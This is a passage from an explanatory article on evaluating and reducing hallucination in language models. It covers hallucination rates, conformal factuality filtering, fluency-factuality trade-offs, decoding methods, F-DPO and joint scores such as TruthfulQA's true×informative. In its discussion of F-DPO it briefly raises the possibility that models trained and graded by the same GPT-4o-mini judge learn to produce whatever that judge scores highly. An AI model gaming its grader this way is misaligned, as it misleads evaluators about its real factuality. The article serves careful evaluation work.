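The latest rates vary widely. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% with maximum reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% with high effort and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, both with maximum effort. Astra still had the second-highest accuracy, behind Fable 5.2. The effort setting also matters, as the leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort.

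A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of 8%, one of the lowest on the leaderboard. A model could reach 8% by answering 5 of 100 questions correctly, answering 8 incorrectly and declining the other 87.

The rate is more useful for comparing models with similar accuracy, because their denominators are then similar too. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, which means GPT-6 Astra gave fewer wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59%, but the questions changed in October, so the higher figure doesn't show that it hallucinates more than GPT-6 Astra.

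Gemini 3 Pro Preview's hallucination rate of 88% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports this rate alongside an accuracy of 54%, so the model failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to about 40%. The article describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, which can't be right because the two percentages add up to more than 100%.

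### Vague answers

A model can also withhold part of an answer. If something happened in 1847, "in the 1800s" is true but gives only the century. Coverage doesn't measure this partial abstention, because the model did answer.

A vague answer such as "in the 1800s" gets full marks on a test that only checks whether a statement is true, but none on a test that requires the exact year. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading favours a bluff such as "September 30" over "Sometime in autumn".

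AA-Omniscience has a "partially correct" category for answers that are accurate and nearly complete but lack the required detail. For example, the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place is 24.8, and "25" is partially correct. Partial answers add nothing to the main score. They count in the denominator of the hallucination rate, but not as errors. An intervention that rounds off wrong answers until they are roughly true will therefore improve both figures. Rounding off right answers will lower the main score, but it will also lower the hallucination rate, because the denominator grows.

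A finer method scores a true answer by how far it narrows down the possibilities. Suppose the event could have happened in any of 1,000 years. An evaluator could give three points for the right year, two for the right decade, one for the right century and none for a false answer, so each point represents a tenfold narrowing. If the model is 40% sure of 1847, 70% sure of the 1840s and 95% sure of the 1800s, its expected scores are 1.2, 1.4 and 0.95, so the decade is the best answer. Exact-match grading would favour the year, and grading for truth alone would favour the century.

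Dates and numbers suit this method because anyone can count the possibilities. Other answers must be ordered by which implies which. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, give the example of Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. If he was born on that farm, he was born in Kentucky, and therefore in the United States. Each step is less specific and harder to get wrong. The ordering doesn't determine how many points an answer should lose at each step, though, and many answers can't be ordered this neatly.

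### Deleting claims to reach a chosen error rate

In a long answer, the equivalent of declining a question is leaving out a claim, a loss that F1@K can partly register. Mohri and Hashimoto address the related problem of how many claims to delete. Their method, conformal factuality, lets the user choose an acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and works as follows:

1. Generate answers to a set of calibration prompts and split them into claims.
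2. Give each claim a confidence score. The best-performing score was the number of times the claim reappeared in five other answers to the same prompt.
3. Have people label each claim as supported or unsupported.
4. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that would remove every unsupported claim.
5. Put these cut-offs in order. With 99 answers and a 10% error rate, choose the 90th.
6. For a new prompt, delete every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off and merge the rest into a text.

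The new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, which is unknown. If the new prompt is drawn in the same way as the calibration prompts, that cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration cut-off, in which case the deletions remove all the unsupported claims. This holds however good or bad the confidence scores are, but with bad scores the method has to delete more true claims to remove the false ones.

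The team tested this on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three collections. For biographies, the method removed about half of the claims and raised the share of answers with no unsupported claims from under a third to about 80%. For real search questions, it removed a quarter of the claims and raised that share by about 15 points. Most biographies lost about half their claims, so the method was not simply withholding the hard ones, but it could still leave them with little detail. For example, GPT-4 originally described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as an activist and historian and discussed his party, campaigns and specialism. The filtered version was two fluent sentences that gave his dates, nationality, region and occupation as a political activist.

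The guarantee covers an average over prompts, so reliability can differ between groups of prompts. If half the prompts concern famous people and half obscure ones, an 80% guarantee can be met with 95% reliability for the famous and 65% for the obscure. The guarantee also requires new prompts to resemble the calibration prompts, so a cut-off chosen for biographies may fail on medical questions. An intervention that changes how the model writes or how its confidence scores behave calls for a new calibration.

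Results also vary by chance when the calibration set is small. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 prompts in half, choosing the cut-off on one half and testing it on the other. The average was close to the target, but the results had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The guarantee also depends on the annotators' judgments of which claims were supported, including any mistakes. The annotators checked claims with Google and counted subjective statements as supported.

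Finally, the guarantee does not require the answer to be useful. If every claim falls below the cut-off, the method returns an empty answer, which meets the guarantee because it contains no false claims. Huang lists this as the method's main limitation. Deleting claims can also break an argument or calculation, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning whose steps depend on each other, which the original treats as a set of separate claims.

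### Asking for a level of factuality

In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to do this kind of filtering itself as it writes. The user asks for a biography and specifies a target, such as 80%. The output meets the target if Wikipedia supports at least that share of its facts.

To make training examples, the team had Mistral-7B-Instruct write ordinary biographies, which GPT-4 split into facts. Mistral then judged whether each fact was true, and its probability for "True" served as a confidence score. The team deleted the least certain facts until the rest met the target, and GPT-4 merged these into a paragraph, keeping the original phrasing where possible. They repeated this for ten targets from 10% to 100% and fine-tuned Mistral on the resulting 3,302 examples.

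They tested the result on 183 other people. The table gives the percentage of biographies that met each target.

| | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Target stated in the prompt, no training | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Target stated in the prompt, after training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Stating the target did not help without training. Training helped, but most biographies still missed every target. The 130% relative gain the paper reports for the 90% target is accurate, but it amounts to about seven more successes per 100 biographies.

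The trained model also met the strictest target most often. A biography with no unsupported facts also meets the 80% target, so asking for 100% would have met that target at least 23.6% of the time, compared with 18.7% when the prompt asked for 80%. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, because it tells the model to output information that it is "80%" confident about. Being 80% sure of each fact doesn't guarantee that 80% of the facts will be right. If a biography had ten independent facts, each 80% likely to be true, at least eight would be true only about 68% of the time.

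Gong and colleagues also report that the trained model gave somewhat more information than the prompted one at the same level of factuality, though they acknowledge that the gap is not large. They define informativeness in their introduction as the number of supported facts relative to the length of the text, but in their methods section as the total number of facts, "whether correct or not". Under the second definition, adding a false fact makes a biography more informative. The choice of definition matters less when the two models have equal factuality, because the one with more facts in total then also has more supported facts. It matters a great deal when factuality differs, because a model could appear to balance accuracy and detail well even though much of the detail is false.

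## Whether fluency and factuality must trade off

Several of the interventions described so far made a model's statements more accurate but its text more repetitive, shorter or vaguer. Researchers often call such a result a trade-off, which can mean any of three things:

- Fluency and factuality conflict in principle, so no possible system could have the best of both.
- They conflict for the best systems now available, so anyone who wants more of one has to accept less of the other.
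- A particular intervention improves one and damages the other.

An experiment on one intervention can establish only the last of these. Suppose four versions of a model have the following scores.

| Version | Supported claims | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 4.6 |
| B | 80% | 4.3 |
| C | 85% | 3.4 |
| D | 72% | 4.0 |

An intervention that turns version D into version C raises accuracy and lowers fluency. But version B is better than D on both scores, so a different intervention could have improved both. A, B and C form the frontier, which shows the best attainable score on one quality for each level of the other. Every frontier with more than one point slopes downward, because a version that was worse than another on both scores would not be on it. The slope therefore doesn't show that the conflict is permanent, and someone might still invent a version that beats all four.

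### A proof for translation

The best-known result of this kind for text concerns translation. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) define accuracy as how close a system's translations are, on average, to a reference, which can be the source text, a human translation or both. They define naturalness as how close the system's output as a whole is to ordinary text in the target language, measured by a statistical distance such as KL divergence. A system is perfectly natural if nobody can reliably tell its translations from text that people wrote in that language.

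Let Q be a translation system, Δ(Q) its average distance from the references, and D(Q) the distance between its output distribution and that of ordinary text. The frontier over all possible systems is then

A(N) = the maximum of −Δ(Q) over all systems Q with −D(Q) ≥ N

where N is the minimum naturalness that the evaluator requires. The theorem is that A(N) never rises as N rises, and the proof is short:

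1. Every system that meets a strict naturalness requirement also meets a looser one.
2. Making the requirement stricter can therefore only remove systems from consideration.
3. The best accuracy among the remaining systems can't be higher than it was before.

This reasoning would work for any two qualities, including accuracy and politeness, and it allows A(N) to stay flat. Accuracy and naturalness conflict only if A(N) falls somewhere, and the researchers need a separate argument to show that it does. The most accurate system is perfectly natural only if its output distribution exactly matches that of ordinary text. They insist that the standard for ordinary text must not depend on the source texts, since otherwise "natural English" would mean different things when translating from German and from Japanese. An exact match would then be a coincidence, which they consider extremely unlikely.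 The argument is convincing for translation, but it doesn't show how large the conflict is. They expect it to be mild between Spanish and Catalan and stronger between German and Japanese.

The theorem also shows that if the distance is convex, as KL divergence is, the frontier never falls below a straight line between two of its points. This is because a system could flip a coin for each source text to choose which of two other systems translates it. Its accuracy would be the average of theirs, and its naturalness would be at least the average. As the naturalness requirement becomes stricter, each equal step therefore lowers the best achievable accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

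For example, the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" can be translated as "My teacher is nice", which is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds odd, because German conveys her sex with a word ending, while English needs an extra word that people rarely use here.

Flamich and colleagues also estimated the curve by having Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in a standard test set. For each sentence, they chose the translation with the best weighted sum of an accuracy score and a perplexity score, and they repeated this with many weights. Accuracy fell as the weight on perplexity grew, along a curve of the predicted shape. Choosing the best weighted sum produces a curve of that shape whatever the translations are like, so the shape does not confirm the prediction, although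 they treat it as confirmation. The experiment is more useful for estimating how steep the curve is.

Human ratings of the systems entered in a 2024 translation competition are more informative. Among the weaker systems, accuracy and fluency rose together. Among the strongest, higher accuracy tended to go with lower fluency. Unbabel's system led on the automatic metrics and had high accuracy ratings, but its fluency was lower and human judges preferred other systems. The researchers think Unbabel had optimised it for an accuracy metric. However, only a few systems were near the frontier of accuracy and fluency, and any group chosen this way will tend to show a negative relationship between the two.

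### From translation to factual writing

If accuracy means truth, "My teacher is nice" is still accurate. The English translator leaves out a detail for the sake of fluency, which makes the sentence less informative but not false. A translator has to convey what the source text contains, whereas someone writing a biography can choose which facts to include and how to express them. Truth and fluency conflict only if every true text the writer could produce is unnatural, which is rarely the case. For example, replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" makes a false sentence about Australia's capital true and leaves it just as fluent.

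The three-step proof still works if truth replaces closeness to a reference, but A(N) could now be flat, depending on what counts as ordinary text. People write false things, and if 5% of the statements in the comparison text are false, then 5% of the statements from a system that matches it exactly must also be false. Perfect naturalness would then rule out perfect truthfulness, but only because the evaluator chose comparison text that contains false statements.

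Flamich and colleagues leave this choice to the evaluator and suggest, for example, filtering out slurs. An evaluator could also filter out false statements, or use a collection of correct, well-written answers to the test questions. A system that reproduced the distribution of those answers would be perfectly natural and accurate. Using such a collection breaks the rule that the standard must not depend on the input, but Flamich and colleagues designed that rule for translation and accept that other tasks may not need it.

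Naturalness in the theorem is also broader than fluency. A system that translated only contracts would score badly against a collection of news articles, even if every sentence read well. The theory does not measure how natural a single sentence is, and Flamich and colleagues acknowledge that many translations are both accurate and fluent. Their theorem therefore gives little reason to think that making a factual answer more accurate must make it less fluent.

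### Simpson's paradox

Some translation researchers have argued that accuracy and fluency conflict, while others have found them so highly correlated that human raters can barely separate them. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, argue that both can be right. In Simpson's paradox, a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Here, each group is a set of translations of the same sentence.

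One such sentence is "I issued you a refund of the book." A German translation with the verb "gab" ("gave") scored 23 out of 25 for accuracy and 25 for fluency. Another used the more exact "stellte … aus" ("issued"), but in a tense used mostly in formal writing, and scored 25 for accuracy and 23 for fluency.

In a large collection of machine translations, human ratings of accuracy and fluency had an overall correlation of 0.39. In a collection of translations by learners, the overall correlation was −0.09. But among translations of the same sentence, most correlations were negative in both collections. Easy sentences tend to get translations that are both accurate and fluent, and hard ones tend to get translations that are neither, so the overall correlation hides the trade-off between translations of the same sentence.

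Lim and colleagues also used a translation model to estimate both qualities. They measured accuracy as the probability of the source x given the translation y, and fluency as the probability of y by itself. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

If translators consider only translations close to the most probable one, the left side is roughly constant, so a higher value for one factor on the right requires a lower value for the other. The conflict arises from considering only good translations, and the formula allows a bad translation to improve in both respects.

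The data fitted this pattern, with overall correlations between 0.63 and 0.69 in three collections and mostly negative correlations within sentences. Length probably explains part of the overall correlations, because long sentences get low probabilities on both measures. The sentences with the strongest conflict by this method were not those with the strongest conflict in human ratings, so the two methods seem to detect different things.

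The same paradox can mislead someone evaluating an intervention meant to reduce hallucination. In this invented example, an intervention makes the answer to every prompt more accurate and less fluent.

| Prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fluency before | Fluency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Medium | 70% | 76% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Hard | 40% | 50% | 3.5 | 3.2 |

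Across the six answers, accuracy and fluency have a correlation of 0.92. An evaluator might conclude from that figure alone that the two improve together.

Comparing average fluency is safe only when both versions answer the same prompts. Suppose the original model answers three prompts with an average fluency of 4.17, while the altered model declines the hard prompt and averages 4.3 on the other two. Fluency seems to have improved, but on the two prompts that both versions answered, it fell from 4.5 to 4.3. Evaluators should therefore compare the versions prompt by prompt, and report coverage alongside fluency on the prompts that both answered.

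### Why calibrated models must hallucinate

A system that gave only correct, well-written answers would have to know all the answers, but models learn from limited text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this to derive a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the pieces of information it produces with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in the kind of text it learned from.

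Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday:

1. The training text leaves out many such facts. The share that appear in it exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact from the same source will be new.
2. A calibrated model must give about that much probability to information that was not in its training text.
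3. The model can't tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, and there are far more falsehoods.
4. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

The result is a lower bound:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as the number of possible falsehoods per fact increases. Each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

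The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. Real training text does contain errors, so real hallucination rates could be higher. But the bound covers only arbitrary facts that are rare in the training text, so it does not imply that a model must get arithmetic wrong, contradict a document in its prompt or invent the titles of widely cited articles.

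Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. A model can hallucinate less by giving up calibration, and further training often reduces hallucination this way. A model that always abstains avoids errors, as does one that only repeats true sentences from its training text, but Kalai and colleagues point out that neither models human writing well.

Giving up calibration makes a model worse at predicting text, but not necessarily less grammatical. People write about their lunches, so a good predictor of web pages gives some probability to a sentence about a named person eating a tuna sandwich. A model that avoids inventing such sentences may have a higher cross-entropy on web pages, even though its writing is no worse.

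Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to prevent hallucination. Under nearly the same assumptions, they prove that a model almost certainly hallucinates if it innovates, meaning that it gives any probability to statements outside its training text. If there are at most K true statements and U unseen ones, each unseen statement has at most a K/U chance of being true, because all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That chance is tiny, so on average almost everything new that the model writes is false.

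This is a much stronger conclusion, but it depends on an odd definition of truth. A "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text could produce, regardless of the statement's meaning, so a correct sum that the source could never produce would count as a hallucination. In their main experiment, Das and Srivastava trained very simple models on customer reviews and asked judges whether each new text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the share that were new, but the judges were assessing something closer to fluency than to truth. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on a model's outputs might let it write new things without hallucinating.

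*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that every model must answer some questions wrongly. The proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than what the corresponding model would give. This shows that errors must exist under some definition of the correct answers. It doesn't establish how often models err on questions that people ask, and it doesn't involve fluency.

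In the calibration argument, avoiding falsehoods conflicts with covering the full range of what people write. Kalai and colleagues describe related proofs that a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce some valid output. An intervention that reaches this limit should make answers vaguer or less frequent, but it need not make them repetitive or ungrammatical.

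### Moving the frontier by changing how tokens are chosen

Experiments show that fluency and factuality can conflict under one method and conflict much less under another. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, studied models that continue a given sentence. Greedy decoding produced fewer factual errors than nucleus sampling but often repeated the same text in a loop. Nucleus sampling draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so a larger p allows more randomness.

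The researchers guessed that randomness does most harm late in a sentence. "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't be false yet, but the next few words can make it so. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers p as the sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence,

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

where λ sets how quickly p falls and ω is a floor. With p and λ both at 0.9 and a floor of 0.3, p_t is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. It returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins.

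The table shows results for continuations of true sentences. Errors are the share of names, dates and similar items that don't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Diversity is higher when ten continuations of the same sentence share fewer four-word sequences, and repetition is how often a text ends in a loop.

| Model and decoding | Errors | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, nucleus sampling | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
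| Same model, factual-nucleus, floor 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Same model, factual-nucleus, floor 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Same model, greedy decoding | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Same model after further training, nucleus sampling | 31.6% | 0.81 | 1.4% |
| 530 billion parameters, nucleus sampling | 33.3% | 0.90 | 0.1% |

In the first four rows, each reduction in errors comes with less diversity and more repetition. Factual-nucleus sampling still gave a better trade-off than ordinary nucleus sampling. Lowering p in ordinary nucleus sampling also reduces errors, but Lee and colleagues found that their method made fewer errors at the same level of diversity or repetition.

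The last two rows are better evidence that the trade-off between fluency and factuality was not fixed. Further training on Wikipedia, with the article's title added to each sentence and more emphasis on how sentences end, reduced errors below those of greedy decoding and kept repetition very low. The much larger model did nearly as well without this training. But applying factual-nucleus sampling to the retrained small model cut errors to 23.6% and raised repetition to 14.4%, so a trade-off remained after retraining.

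These models are old, and diversity is different from fluency. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia doesn't need varied answers. Repetition is more closely related to fluency, and it worsened most obviously under greedy decoding. The researchers also report that their method didn't raise perplexity, but this is weak evidence that it preserved fluency, because repetitive loops lower perplexity.

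### Correcting the preferences that a model learns from

A training method from January 2026 is a more recent example. Developers often train models on pairs of answers where people or an automatic judge preferred one answer to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. But judges may prefer a confident, elaborate claim that Australia's capital is Sydney to the single word "Canberra", which teaches the model to make false statements.

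Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, propose a variant of DPO called F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, the method swaps them. When only one answer is factual, it also requires the model to favour that answer by a larger margin. They trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on 45,000 pairs.

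On the team's own test questions, GPT-4o-mini rated all seven models more helpful after ordinary DPO, but five of them hallucinated more than before. With F-DPO, all seven were more helpful and hallucinated less than with DPO, so someone who had tested only DPO might have concluded that helpfulness and factuality conflict. Compared with the original models, the F-DPO versions were all more helpful, and six of the seven hallucinated less. The largest drop in hallucination was for Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% of answers to 8.4%. For Gemma-2-2B, hallucination rose from 9.8% to 11.6%.

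The gains were much smaller on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general requests. Helpfulness held steady or rose in six of the seven models, mostly by less than 0.05 points out of 10. Qwen3-8B's helpfulness fell from 8.21 to 8.00, and Chaduvula and colleagues describe this drop as a trade-off with factuality. But its factuality score also fell on the same requests, from 8.48 to 8.33, and its hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Since its helpfulness and factuality fell together on AlpacaEval and rose together on the other test, neither test shows a trade-off for this model.

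There are reasons to be cautious about the improvements too. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may have learned to produce answers that it scores highly. It was instructed to label vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, which would encourage fuller and therefore more helpful answers. It also gave one response a factuality score of 1 out of 10 for promoting illegal behaviour, which is a different fault from being false. Finally, the team measured helpfulness rather than fluency, and a helpful answer can be clumsily written.

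### Poor methods and real limits

An evaluator needs only one better alternative to show that a conflict comes from a poor method. If another intervention on the same model and prompts achieves the same factual gain with less damage to fluency, the extra damage was avoidable. F-DPO is such an alternative for the conflict between helpfulness and factuality under DPO, provided the judge is reliable. Some damage looks avoidable even without such a comparison. For example, the edited captioning model kept repeating "rice pilaf", which did not make the caption more accurate.

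It is much harder to show that a trade-off is unavoidable, because failing to find a better method doesn't prove that none exists. The argument has to cover every possible system, and its strength depends on its assumptions. The case is strongest when a model lacks the relevant information, such as someone's birthday. It can guess, give a vague answer or decline, but no wording will make the answer both specific and reliable. A task can also limit fluency by dictating exactly what the text must include, as in translation or a legal summary that has to keep every qualification.

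Evaluators can partly separate these causes by putting the missing facts in the prompt and testing again with the intervention still on. If the model now gives full, accurate and fluent answers, the earlier problems probably came from a lack of knowledge. If it still repeats itself or writes broken sentences, the intervention is probably damaging the writing directly, and a weaker setting or a different method may avoid this.

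## Combining the scores into one number

An evaluator who has found several versions of a model on the frontier still has to choose one, and the choice depends on how much fluency they would give up for accuracy. A joint score makes this tradeoff with a formula that combines two or more quality scores into one number, and the choice of formula can change which version scores highest.

### Four ways to combine two scores

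Suppose system X scores 0.95 for factuality and 0.50 for fluency, while system Y scores 0.70 for both. Evaluators mostly use one of four rules:

- The arithmetic mean adds the two scores and divides by two.
- The product multiplies them.
- The harmonic mean, which F1@K also uses, is twice the product divided by the sum. It counts as zero if either score is zero.
- A gate sets a minimum for one score. A system below the minimum gets zero, and any other system keeps its score on the other quality.

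| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.725 | 0.700 | X |
| Product | 0.475 | 0.490 | Y |
| Harmonic mean | 0.655 | 0.700 | Y |
| Gate, fluency at least 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.70 | X |
| Gate, fluency at least 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 | Y |

The rules weight fluency differently. For system X, a small gain in fluency raises the combined score as much as an equal gain in factuality under the arithmetic mean, 1.9 times as much under the product and 3.6 times as much under the harmonic mean. Under a gate, fluency above the minimum has no effect on the score, but crossing the minimum changes the result sharply. With a minimum of 0.60, systems at 0.59 and 0.61 get completely different results even if the gap between them is noise.

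Even the way a rating scale is converted can change the winner. Suppose judges rated fluency from 1 to 5 and gave X a 3 and Y a 3.8. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 gives the 0.50 and 0.70 used above. Dividing the same ratings by 5 instead gives 0.60 and 0.76, and X then wins under the product (0.57 to 0.53) and narrowly under the harmonic mean.

If every answer gets only a yes or a no on each quality, the product, the harmonic mean and the gate all agree. Each gives 1 to an answer that passes both tests and 0 to any other answer, so the average over the answers is the share that pass both. The arithmetic mean still differs because it gives half a point to an answer that passes only one test.

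### True × informative and the ITI study

The best-known joint score in work on hallucination is TruthfulQA's "true × informative". Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used it as their main metric for an early form of activation steering, ITI, that later papers still use as a baseline. They had noticed that LLaMA-7B's internal states distinguished true answers from false ones far better than the model's own answers did. ITI tries to exploit this difference:

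1. Feed the model TruthfulQA questions paired with true and false answers, and record the output of every attention head.
2. Train a small classifier on each head's output to tell the true answers from the false ones. The best head reached 83.3% accuracy on pairs the classifier had not seen.
3. Select the K heads with the most accurate classifiers.
4. For each selected head, find the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.
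5. While the model writes, shift each selected head's output in that direction by α standard deviations, and repeat this for every token.

K and α together set the intervention strength. As Li and colleagues raised it, the joint score rose and then fell. Stronger steering produced more truthful answers, but also more replies of "I have no comment", which count as true but uninformative. The product peaks when a further percentage gain in truth no longer makes up for the percentage loss in informativeness. With truth at 50% and informativeness at 90%, for example, a gain of one point in truth offsets a loss of 1.8 points in informativeness. That ratio comes from the formula, and a user who is afraid of false answers might prefer a strength well past the peak. Li and colleagues therefore advise users to choose α for their own needs. They chose 48 heads and an α of 15 after looking at several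 scores.

The table shows their main results. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B further trained to follow instructions. Cross-entropy is measured on ordinary web text, and KL divergence is measured from the same model without the intervention.

| Model | True | True × informative | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 30.5% | 2.16 | 0 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned for truth | 47.1% | 36.1% | 2.10 | 0.01 |
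| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 49.1% | 43.5% | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 66.6% | 65.1% | 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 2.63 | 0 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 88.6% | 74.0% | 3.36 | 1.41 |

Vicuna's truth score rose by 33 points but its joint score by only 22.5, so roughly a third of the gain in truth came from answers that gave the user little or nothing. The joint score handles this loss sensibly, but it does not include the last two columns, cross-entropy and KL divergence. Vicuna's cross-entropy rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so its perplexity on web text doubled from about 14 to 29. Its KL divergence of 1.41 is more than four times the 0.31 in the earlier example, where an intervention raised the probability of "Canberra" from 45% to 80%.

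With ITI, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. But choosing a method by its joint score alone can favor one that greatly raises perplexity. In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing what to edit in LLaMA-7B. Editing every head gave a joint score of 35.4% and a perplexity of about 9, close to the unaltered model's. Editing individual numbers selected from across the heads raised the joint score to 39.2%, but perplexity was about 55.

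### A higher joint score with more false answers

The decoding method DoLa raised LLaMA-33B's joint score from 31.7% to 49.1%, while its truth score fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The original model replied "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions, and DoLa cut this to 8.2% (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, *DoLa*, 2023).

When asked about the effects of red shoes, for example, the original model replied that it had no comment. With DoLa, it replied that red shoes make it harder to hide because people notice them easily, which the automatic judge marked as false. A joint score that counts only answers that are both true and informative gives no credit for either reply, so it penalizes a false answer no more than a refusal.

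DoLa may still be worth using here. Per 100 questions, it produced 17.4 more answers that were both true and informative than the original model did, and 6.1 more false ones. The original model is better only if the harm of a false answer is more than about 2.9 times the benefit of a true and informative one. This calculation is possible only because Chuang and colleagues published the separate truth scores.

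### Multiplying averages or counting answers

"True × informative" can mean either the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative answers, or the number of answers that are both true and informative.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are true and 60 are informative. Multiplying the two averages gives 36%, but the share of answers that are both true and informative can be higher or lower. If the same 60 answers pass both tests, the share is 60%. If all 40 false answers are informative, only 20 true answers are informative, so the share is 20%. In general, if T is the share of answers that are true and I is the share that are informative, the share that are both can range from T + I − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of T and I.

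TruthfulQA results tend to fall near the bottom of this range because a refusal counts as true and a false answer is almost always informative. In the original test by Lin and colleagues, 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, and another 42% were false but all informative, so 63% were informative in total. Multiplying this by the 58% that were true would have given 37% instead of the actual 21%.

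When no answer fails both tests, the product is too high by (1 − T)(1 − I). That is 16 percentage points if both shares are 60% and one point if both are 90%. The choice of calculation therefore matters most for weak models and for interventions that cause many refusals.

The DoLa paper seems to mix the two calculations in one table. For the original LLaMA-33B, the truth and informativeness scores multiply to 43.1%, but the table gives 31.7%, so this must be a count. The table also covers contrastive decoding, which contrasts the model with a smaller one. Its scores were 81.5% and 45.0%, and its joint score is their product, 36.7%. The joint scores for the two other model sizes tested with this method are also products. If a count for contrastive decoding fell near the bottom of the possible range, as the counts in the other rows do, it would be about 27%, which would put the method below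 the original model instead of above it. DoLa's lead over contrastive decoding would then grow, so this probable inconsistency does not favour DoLa.

Both calculations were still in use in 2026. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the two labels for each answer and then averages the products, which gives a count. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the two percentages. Its method raised this score from 51.8 to 80.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but these scores aren't comparable with Dalili and colleagues' results, even though the two metrics have almost the same name.

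An experiment by Dalili and colleagues shows how much the way scores are combined can change the conclusion. They removed the part of COBRAS, their steering method, that weakens the steering when the model's states already look truthful. The answers were then 81.5% true and 52.1% informative. Counting the answers that were both gave a joint score of 34.3%, well below the unsteered model's 43.0%. Multiplying the two averages would have given 42.5%, making this version look almost as good as the unsteered model.

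### AxBench and the harmonic mean

The true × informative score leaves out fluency. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering in general, uses a joint score that includes it. Each steering method has to make a Gemma-2 model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. An LLM judge gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it incorporates the concept, how well it relates to the request, and how fluent it is.

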